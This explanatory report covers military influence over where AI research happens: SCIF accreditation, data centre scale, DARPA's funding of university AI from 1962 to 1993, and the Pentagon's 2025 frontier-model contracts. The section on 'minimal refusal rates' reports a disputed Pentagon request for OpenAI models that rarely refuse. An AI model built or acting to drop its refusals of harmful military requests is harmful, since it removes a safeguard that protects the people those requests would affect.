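# Military funding and secure facilities in AI research

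## What a secure AI facility is, and what it would take to halt or move AI research

Defence and intelligence agencies have influenced where people build artificial intelligence since the 1960s, when the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) paid for much of the work at a few American universities. Private companies now build the most capable systems, mostly in commercial data centres and with commercial money. The agencies still have influence because they buy the finished systems, run them on secret networks, lease out military land, and decide which companies and buildings may handle secrets.

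How far a government can use any of this to stop AI research, or keep it in one place, depends on what the research physically consists of. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers *train* it by setting its *weights*, which are numbers learned from data. Running the trained model to produce answers is *inference*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this without the developer's help.

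### What frontier development needs, and how easily it moves

Frontier development needs researchers, data, weights, and large amounts of chips and electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest one in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers, and compares this with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its chips have the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit. Epoch AI warns that about one estimate in five misses the true figure by more than a factor of 1.4. It also warns that a site may run many jobs at once, so the figures are an upper limit on what a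 company could put into a single training run there.

According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, contractors began clearing land for the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, in February 2024, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, and by October 2026 the site had reached 1,037 megawatts at a capital cost of about $39 billion. Sixteen months from clearing land to first operation is quick for the sites that Epoch tracks. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range for them of just over a year to about 3.6 years.

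Nobody can move a facility like that, and removing its chips helps only if another building with enough power is ready. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained that he might have chips in inventory and nowhere to plug them in, according to *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter by ambitioncapital. But a site can change users quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contracted for the entire capacity of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis. Anthropic gained 340 megawatts of computing without any chips being moved.

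Few people need to live near an AI data centre. Capital Brief's *Anthropic to spend USD50b building custom AI data centres in US* reported that Anthropic expected its $50 billion of custom data centres to create about 800 permanent jobs, or roughly one for every $60 million. Researchers can work in offices elsewhere and use the chips over a network. They can also move to another city or employer and take their knowledge with them.

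Knowledge of how to train models may be the most mobile input to AI research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with model weights, which a company can keep as a file on a few guarded servers. Know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, while stolen training methods can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

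Data is as easy to copy as model weights, unless it is secret. Secret data may be kept only on systems that the government has approved, so any computing that uses it has to be done there.

### Research, training, fine-tuning and inference

"AI development" covers activities that depend on people and chips to very different degrees, and a defence body may control one of these activities and have no say in the rest. Research means trying out ideas, which takes chips for experiments and people who can talk to each other. Training a new frontier model takes the largest concentration of chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, written when OpenAI's Stargate sites were still a proposal, explained that most of a large run had to happen within a small area because the chips need such fast connections, but researchers were already trying to spread runs more widely. Fine-tuning,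 which adjusts a trained model for some purpose, costs much less but can still matter a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied after the main training run can bring large jumps in capability.

Inference is probably the easiest part of AI work to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centers that only run inference. Data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, divide the system into parts. The software stays fixed, and few people may enter. RAND's researchers think builders could start today with proven technology. They recommend a detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so the claim has not yet been tested.

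The same restrictions would make such a building a poor place for research, because researchers constantly change their software. A military could therefore keep running a model on its own systems after the developer had stopped training new ones, but it would depend on the developer for every new version.

### How a site becomes secure

The United States classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Officials also divide some intelligence material into compartments, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to them. People may handle this "sensitive compartmented information" only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, which is a room or building that an agency has approved. This approval is called an *accreditation*, and computer systems need their own. A *classified network* is a government computer network for classified information, separate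 from the public internet. An *air gap* is a physical separation from outside networks, so that data enters and leaves only by controlled transfer.

A company needs a clearance before it can do classified work. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) describe the process for the law firm Holland & Knight in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*. A government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's structure and integrity, and whether foreigners own, control or influence it. Key managers and the staff who will see classified information also go through personal clearance. Some cleared companies have nowhere of their own to keep classified material, so their staff work at a government site or in another contractor's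 building.

The rules for the building go back to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Precision Federal, a contractor, says that in practice they mean soundproofing, shielding against radio signals where the agency requires it, monitoring day and night, and strict control of any electronic device that goes in or out.

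ODNI's *Report on Common Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility* (2020) explains that every SCIF needs a sponsoring agency and that a private firm's accreditation goes with a specific contract. A company therefore cannot build a SCIF on speculation and then ask for approval. Contracts may differ on whether they allow open storage of documents, even in the same building. An agency can withdraw its approval under a procedure in ODNI's *ICS 705-2*. Withdrawal ends compartmented work at the site but does not stop anyone from training a model there on ordinary data.

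These rules predate large AI data centres, and researchers have proposed a separate scale for them. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a site could probably repel. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn Level 5 into requirements. It is based on the view that AI developers need their own standard, which should reduce their productivity as little as possible.

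To protect know-how at the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated buildings, on-site living quarters, cleared staff, limits on travel and no remote work. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a drawback in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The 20 experts they consulted disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Those with an intelligence background mostly thought the advanced physical measures essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that the strictest measures would slow the work.

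### What the approvals cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* argues that the system keeps good suppliers out because creating a classified site takes a small firm or a university years and often costs too much. It cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in January 2024, in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Contracting officers in a hurry add to the problem when they choose only vendors that already have a site. The paper is a proposal for legislation and gives no prices, and the survey ranking does not measure how many months firms lose.

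Estimates of the cost and time needed to build a SCIF vary, and come mostly from people who build, lease or sell such space. Precision Federal estimates that a small SCIF, with two or three workstations and a conference room, costs $250,000 to $750,000 to build. Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives 24 to 36 months for accreditation. A firm also has to take the risk early, because it cannot read a classified request for proposals without access to a SCIF, a speaker told Federal News Network.

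The Federation proposes shared space that a third party would run for many firms. ODNI considered a similar idea in 2020 and rejected it, arguing in its report that inspectors' time is scarce, that a company with an accredited room and no contract would have an unfair advantage over its competitors, and that existing agreements to share SCIFs worked well. The Pentagon has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In September 2026 it announced about 50 mobile SCIFs, some of them for military bases. Firms will still need their own clearance to use one, and Burkhart and colleagues could not determine who would pay.

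This dispute is about small firms. At a site that costs $39 billion, a few secure rooms add little to the price, and delay is the more serious problem. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and the world's largest data centre stood idle for two years awaiting accreditation, it would open with less than a tenth of the new record-holder's capacity. The example is too harsh, since inspectors can work alongside builders, and the estimates above are for offices rather than halls of chips. But it suggests why a developer would rather train a model in an ordinary data centre and move the finished weights to a classified network, even though chips are scarce there.

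### Funder, customer, landlord, regulator

A defence body can affect the location of AI work in four capacities.

The military's influence as a *funder* depends on how much of the research budget it supplies. An agency has more influence over a laboratory that depends on its grants than over a company with billions in commercial revenue, which can give up the funding. Some of the Pentagon's money is distributed through *other transaction agreements*, which are contracts for prototypes that fall outside the normal procurement rules and involve less disclosure.

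As a *customer*, the Pentagon buys a product and sets terms. It can insist that the model run on its own networks with cleared staff present, which moves inference and a few engineers but not training. It can also ask for an *any lawful use* term, which lets it use the model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says.

As a *landlord*, the military owns the land. Under an *enhanced use lease*, a private developer builds on that land and pays rent in money or in kind. The parts of AI development that can't be moved, the power and the buildings, are then on a site where the military controls entry.

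A *regulator* doesn't have to spend money. It grants or refuses clearances and accreditation, and reviews foreign ownership. An agency can also exclude a supplier's products from its contracts through a *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that the supplier poses a danger.

One department often fills several of these roles at once. The Pentagon, for example, will put mobile SCIFs on its own bases for firms that work on its contracts and hold clearances from its security agency. The roles are harder to tell apart in China, where the policy of *military–civil fusion* aims to share technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies.

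### Halts, relocations and four questions

A *halt* is a stop to the training of more capable models, by order, by agreement or by choice. Many measures that look like halts would not stop training. On October 6, 2026, Memphis councillors put off for the second time a decision on a 12-month moratorium on new data centres, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. Training at Colossus 2 could have continued even if they had passed it. A developer that loses a defence contract or an accreditation can also keep training if it has other customers and other buildings.

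Someone would still have to define what a real halt covers. If it covers only the large initial training run, developers can keep raising capability through fine-tuning. If research continues, methods will keep improving during the halt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same chips could do almost three times as much after a year's halt in which research continued.

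A *relocation* is the movement of people, chips or weights to another site or country. These can move separately. Weights can be sent by cable and people can fly, but both need chips at the destination, and few places outside the United States are the right size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Even a short move can change which regulator applies. The owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines to power it just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

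Four questions help determine what a defence body can do in a given case: who pays, who owns the site, who can stop the work, and whether the work can move. They apply to a university laboratory in 1965 as well as to a data centre on an air base in 2026.

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them, so the work is commercially funded. Anthropic could choose to stop its training there, and Amazon could presumably cut off its access, depending on their contract. The Pentagon neither owns nor uses the chips, so it would have to act through its dealings with the two companies or through the law. Anthropic could move the weights in an afternoon, and most of the researchers already work elsewhere. To continue at the same scale, though, it would need another thousand megawatts elsewhere, and in November 2026 the only larger site Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2.

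## How the Pentagon funded university AI laboratories, 1962–1993

In the mid-1960s, one small office in the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for most of the AI research in the United States. The universities it funded owned the laboratories, employed the researchers and largely chose what to work on. ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when Congress had "Defense" added to its name.

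The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) covers these years as part of a wider study of government support for computing. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman tell the story from closer to DARPA, which commissioned the book, argued with them over control of the text, and withdrew its support before they finished.

### Large grants with few conditions

AI research had other funders before ARPA. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. Modest military funding arrived almost as early. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. MIT's AI project started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, all from a military-funded laboratory. IBM might have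 become the field's main patron, but around 1960 an internal report there argued strongly against broad support for AI.

ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work as partners. He argued that AI belonged in a defence agency because it was a key to better command-and-control systems. The office had a director, a few programme managers and hardly any other staff, and it could approve a proposal in weeks or even days.

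One early grant went to Project MAC at MIT, which worked mainly on letting many people share a single computer. According to the National Research Council, the project had $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider had helped Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague, develop the proposal, and then apparently reviewed it himself without outside advice. He later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman think such arrangements would have seemed questionable in later decades, but found few complaints about them, even among researchers outside ARPA's circle.

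Stanford became a centre of AI largely because John McCarthy, who had co-founded the MIT project, moved there in 1963 and set up a laboratory. ARPA's money soon made it the third main centre after MIT and Carnegie Tech (Carnegie Mellon from 1967). The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) joined them in 1966. Another nine universities made up a second tier.

Allen Newell, who led much of the work at Carnegie, recalled that applicants told ARPA only in general terms what they planned to do. Once a grant arrived, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with." ARPA renewed its contracts with at least three of the favoured centres every three years, so those centres could hire and train students without looking for the next grant.

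The National Research Council says that DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. By its figures, DARPA supplied about $78 million of the $106 million in federal AI funding in 1984, or 73 percent. That total does not include companies' own spending.

ARPA had a practical reason to concentrate its money at a few institutions, since a powerful computer in the 1960s was enormous and very expensive. But Roland and Shiman report the complaint that a few institutions with similar views set the agenda for everyone, while other universities never got the chance to become good. ARPA later tried to reduce the need for so many machines by linking its sites in a network, the ARPANET, so that researchers could use computers elsewhere. Some of the people it funded were unenthusiastic because they feared strangers would use up their computer time.

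ARPA therefore controlled this work only through its funding. It could decline to renew a contract, which would have seriously hurt a laboratory with no other funder of similar size. But it did not own the campuses, and researchers could take their ideas to any employer with a large enough computer.

### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s the Vietnam War had sharpened public concern about the military's dominance of university science. In November 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that allowed the Pentagon to fund a research project only if it had a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", as quoted in *1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. This restriction was narrower than the ban on basic research that Roland and Shiman describe. A study of machine reasoning could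 still qualify if someone could tie it to a military task.

Congress dropped the provision a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, recalled that the amendment created a lot of paperwork and forced him to include more development alongside the research. When he described AI to Congress, he stressed its possible impact and left out the theory. The Pentagon also transferred several basic computer science programmes to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

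Even so, the National Research Council found that AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much. Researchers had to write more interim reports and promise more tangible results. The amendment probably mattered most as a warning about what Congress would tolerate. A later director of DARPA acted on that warning much more than Roberts had.

### Heilmeier and the speech programme

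George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA, became director of DARPA in 1975. He wanted to know what was new about every proposal, how to measure its success, and what its milestones were. By his account, a group of AI researchers told him his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He thought this was irresponsible.

At the start of the 1970s, DARPA's computing office spent about 60 percent of its budget on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. By the 1980 budget, the split was 42 to 58. The office's total budget stagnated under Heilmeier, at a time of high inflation. Licklider returned to run the office in 1974 but left after 20 months, and DARPA had great difficulty finding a successor.

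DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, where researchers had built the mobile robot Shakey. The National Research Council connects this shift partly to a sceptical British survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1973. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office in the 1980s, maintained that Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States. The causes are hard to separate because the amendment, the report and Heilmeier all pushed in the same direction within about six years.

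Roberts started DARPA's speech programme in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years. The target its advisers set was a system that could understand a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest and may have exceeded the target. But nobody had worked out in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the five-year follow-up Roberts had intended.

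Two of the students, James and Janet Baker, had moved to Carnegie Mellon because their previous university had neither speech experts nor enough computing power. The Bakers relied on statistics, such as how often one word follows another, while most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and context. In 1975 they joined IBM, where a research group continued to work on speech with the company's own money. They then moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. When Exxon left the business, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. By 1997 the firm was selling software that could take dictation at a normal speaking pace.

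The work continued without DARPA while IBM and Exxon employed the Bakers, and the method that succeeded commercially was one that most AI researchers had thought unpromising. But the work was only partly independent of DARPA. The Bakers had learned to do it at a DARPA-funded laboratory, and Dragon won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, long before it had a mass-market product.

### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

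Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He believed that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for large advances, and that DARPA could produce intelligent machines by funding all three together. This idea became the Strategic Computing Initiative.

Kahn's superior, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for things they could imagine using. Kahn thought it was more or less futile to specify such products in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper prevailed, and the October 1983 plan promised each service one application.

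The Army would get an autonomous vehicle that could drive 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, to scout a target and report back. Planners estimated that the vehicle needed an *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, able to use 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems managed 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision would require a computer at least 250 times faster than those then available, yet small enough to fit on board. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer that helped with tasks ranging from monitoring the aircraft's systems to tactics. The Navy's battle management system would estimate what enemy forces were doing, propose strikes and simulate the results.

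Cooper also cited competition from Japan, whose government had announced its own programme to build intelligent computers. He had been there and thought the Japanese were far behind, but he later admitted using the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Congress approved the initiative in December 1983. It cost $1,000,417,775.68 up to 1993, according to DARPA's accounts. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than the combined $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

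The money for Strategic Computing was new, so nobody in computing had to lose a grant to pay for it. At a conference in 1985, one participant said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Much of the money went to different places from the grants of the 1960s. About 60 percent was for industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms.

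### The objections

Opposition came from within the profession. In 1981 a group of computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began an electronic discussion about nuclear war, which led to the organisation Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Its members accused DARPA of planning "killer robots" and asked who would write the rules for an armed vehicle, and how a computer would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. One leading critic, Severo Ornstein, had worked with Kahn on the winning bid to build the ARPANET.

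DARPA's grants were often quite open in practice. Researchers published their results and founded companies on them. When the firm that built the ARPANET wanted to keep its code private, DARPA insisted on sharing it with other users of the network. Strategic Computing was mostly public too, although some secret funds passed through its budget. A former DARPA official told Roland and Shiman that about as much secret money came in as went out.

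The critics objected mainly to how the research would be used, and this objection applied even to work that was not secret. In their view, anyone who designed a chip or studied cognition for Strategic Computing was helping to build autonomous weapons. The fairness of that charge depends on how closely the research was tied to a weapon, so it is stronger against the Army's vehicle than against the early grants, which paid for tools that anyone could use. Most of the profession accepted the money, and many of those who doubted DARPA's promises considered them DARPA's responsibility.

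Some doubts were technical. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for one of IBM's most important computers, served on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the plan. He thought the plan favoured glamorous ideas over feasible ones and might waste the efforts of a generation of young scientists.

### What it delivered and why it ended

Brooks was largely right about the applications. DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle, though Carnegie Mellon continued with experimental self-driving vehicles called NavLab. DARPA also cancelled the pilot's associate, after getting some useful components from it. The battle management project did better, producing two expert systems for the Navy for planning and analysis.

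Few people had predicted which areas of the underlying research would succeed. Computer vision and expert systems had looked the most promising but were the biggest disappointments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA and the government's standards bureau ran annual tests on agreed material, which avoided the arguments of the 1970s and spread good methods quickly. Critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

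DART, a logistics program that DARPA added later, helped to move troops and equipment for the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to an AI researchers' association, a former DARPA director said that DART alone justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. Both the association and the director had an interest in believing this, and the claim is at least hard to check.

Roland and Shiman attribute the failure mainly to a lack of integration between the parts. The vehicle's contractors had to design around vision software that did not exist yet, and nobody could say when it would. Kahn, Cooper and the programme's first manager all left in 1985, and the historians count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 fell harder on programmes like Strategic Computing because President Reagan protected his missile defence programme.

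By the late 1980s DARPA could see that it would not get intelligent machines, and it redirected the effort towards very fast computers for problems such as weather modelling. Nobody announced that the original effort had ended, and funding continued under the old budget heading until 1993. Congress's auditors noticed the change that year, but Congress did not ask for an accounting.

### How far defence money drove the field

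It seems clear that ARPA determined the size of American AI research in the 1960s. Newell said that support on that scale had not been in his group's "wildest imaginings". IBM had already decided not to fund anything similar. If ARPA had stopped then, a few people would probably have continued with small grants, as they had in the 1950s.

By the 1980s the field had other sources of support. Federal agencies outside the Pentagon nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research between 1984 and 1988, from $12 million to $35 million, and the Pentagon's share of federal funding for that research fell from 73 to 59 percent. The Pentagon still supplied more than 90 percent of federal funds for applied AI. In terms of federal money alone, a sudden Pentagon withdrawal would therefore have hurt defence contractors more than university theorists.

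When Strategic Computing wound down, work with a commercial use was the most likely to survive. The speech group at MIT replaced DARPA's money with funding from companies. Carnegie Mellon and the defence firm Martin Marietta kept working together on autonomous vehicles. Thinking Machines, which had built computers with thousands of processors working in parallel, stopped making hardware and turned to software services. Some observers blamed DARPA for sheltering it from the market too long. Makers of specialised AI computers had collapsed earlier, but mainly because ordinary workstations became good enough to replace their machines.

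DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Over roughly the same period, AI spread quickly through industry. The number of AI-related patents granted in the United States each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, and private firms held the great majority of them. Patent counts are a poor measure of research, because the rules on patenting software had loosened and many of the ideas dated from the years of generous grants, though companies were by then paying to develop them.

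## The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four companies that had built frontier models with private money. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Unlike the university laboratories of the 1960s, these companies already had their own computers and staff, and the Pentagon came to them as a customer.

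### The awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the first award, to OpenAI, in June 2025. On July 14 it announced all four awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The agreements run for two years, although OpenAI's was due to end in June 2026 until the Pentagon extended it.

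All four contracts are other transaction agreements, which outsiders have trouble tracing. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USAspending.gov, a public website on federal spending, leaves them out. Anyone could once look them up in another federal database, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson's example is a little-noticed $3.5 million agreement from October 2025 under which OpenAI provides "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch.

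A search for xAI's name might also fail. The Pentagon's July 2025 contract notices named Anthropic, Google's public-sector company and a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control*. xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase, since xAI is the only company on CDAO's list without a notice of its own.

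### How much money is involved

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record, shows that the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1 percent of the ceiling, and had added one dollar by March 31, 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* shows the same initial commitment to AIQ Phase. These figures are a minimum, because the Pentagon may have committed more money later or through agreements that are not in the public record.

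The full $200 million, paid at $100 million a year, would be about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue and 1.1 percent of Anthropic's. Annualised revenue is recent sales projected over a year. OpenAI's passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of that year, according to a *Financial Times* report that Poulson cites. The sum on record for OpenAI, spread over two years, is about 0.005 percent of its revenue.

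Anthropic and OpenAI have grown so fast that these percentages are already out of date. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both reports are right, $100 million a year is now about 0.15 percent of either company's annualized revenue.

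The awards are also small compared with the costs of frontier development. At the cost per megawatt of the New Carlisle data centre, $200 million would buy roughly five megawatts, and all four ceilings together would cover about 2 percent of that site. The Pentagon funded the awards from its research and development budget, but it was paying for prototypes built on models that the companies were developing anyway. The awards therefore seem unlikely to have decided whether any company trained its next frontier model.

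OpenAI also sells to the government at a discount. Under a 27-month agreement that GSA, the government's purchasing agency, expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, federal agencies get half off their usage charges, and OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. At the usual fee, a million licences would cost $180 million a year, although a customer of that size would surely negotiate a lower price. OpenAI presumably expects some benefit from government use besides the immediate income.

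### What the companies agreed to do

Little was publicly known about what the agreements contained for more than a year. Then The Intercept, a news outlet, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The purposes it reports do not include training a new frontier model, though the Pentagon redacted some of what it was buying.

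Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise it on its AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google is also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions, and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

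In return, the companies may receive test data for military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". This information is probably the contracts' closest connection to frontier research. A company with military test problems can train its models to do better on them. DARPA's speech tests influenced researchers in a similar way, but those researchers depended on DARPA for money. A company with billions in commercial revenue has much more reason to work on what its other customers want.

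The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have favoured speculative dangers that make the technology look powerful. She would rather the government relied on independent assessments. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon relies on the companies' forecasts alone, but weaker if it also uses other sources, because a company's staff know its unreleased models better than anyone outside does.

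Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, instead thinks the documents cast doubt on the companies' "red lines" against autonomous weapons, because their contracts listed "autonomous systems" among the areas of work. That phrase could cover anything from an armed drone to a self-driving supply vehicle, so it shows that the companies agreed to work close to autonomous weapons, but not that any of them broke a promise.

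The Pentagon later expanded the list of what it was buying and redacted the additions. An amendment of February 27, 2026, provides for OpenAI to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. The Pentagon completely redacted a section of the amendment headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the comparison may be unfair.

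### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial AI models refuse some requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military customer may want that kind of help, and one of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that version P00003 of OpenAI's contract required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which are "designed for national security use cases" and "have minimal refusal rates". Both parties signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI accepted that version.

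OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to those words. He said the Pentagon proposed them in a draft, then removed them after OpenAI rejected them. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later.

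A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might have been "stray voltage" between the released papers and the real contract. He promised to explain the mistake, then stopped answering The Intercept's messages. A Pentagon spokesman later said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This does not rule out its appearing in an earlier contract, but OpenAI's denial covers every contract.

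Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but they dispute whether OpenAI accepted. The February 6 paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because a signature on a version number does not show which text had that number at the time. The final text of P00003 would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had provided it when The Intercept published. The February 27 contract update has the same heading about mission models, but everything under it is blacked out. The Intercept disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, although this hardly affects what the lawyer wrote.

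Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. The phrase could also have a milder meaning, because a developer can stop a model from refusing ordinary military questions and still have it refuse others. Anthropic seems to have done something like this with Claude Gov, its model for classified networks. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic adapted Claude Gov for national security work and for handling classified material, but that the model could still refuse requests and that separate programs monitored its use.

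### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Claude was left out because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over "any lawful use". The site runs at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive unclassified data. Staff use it for many routine office tasks, such as writing planning documents and filling in travel forms.

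The Pentagon's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reported more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the site's first five months. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 76 per user, or fewer than one per working day. Many people had evidently tried the site, but the average user did not rely on it much.

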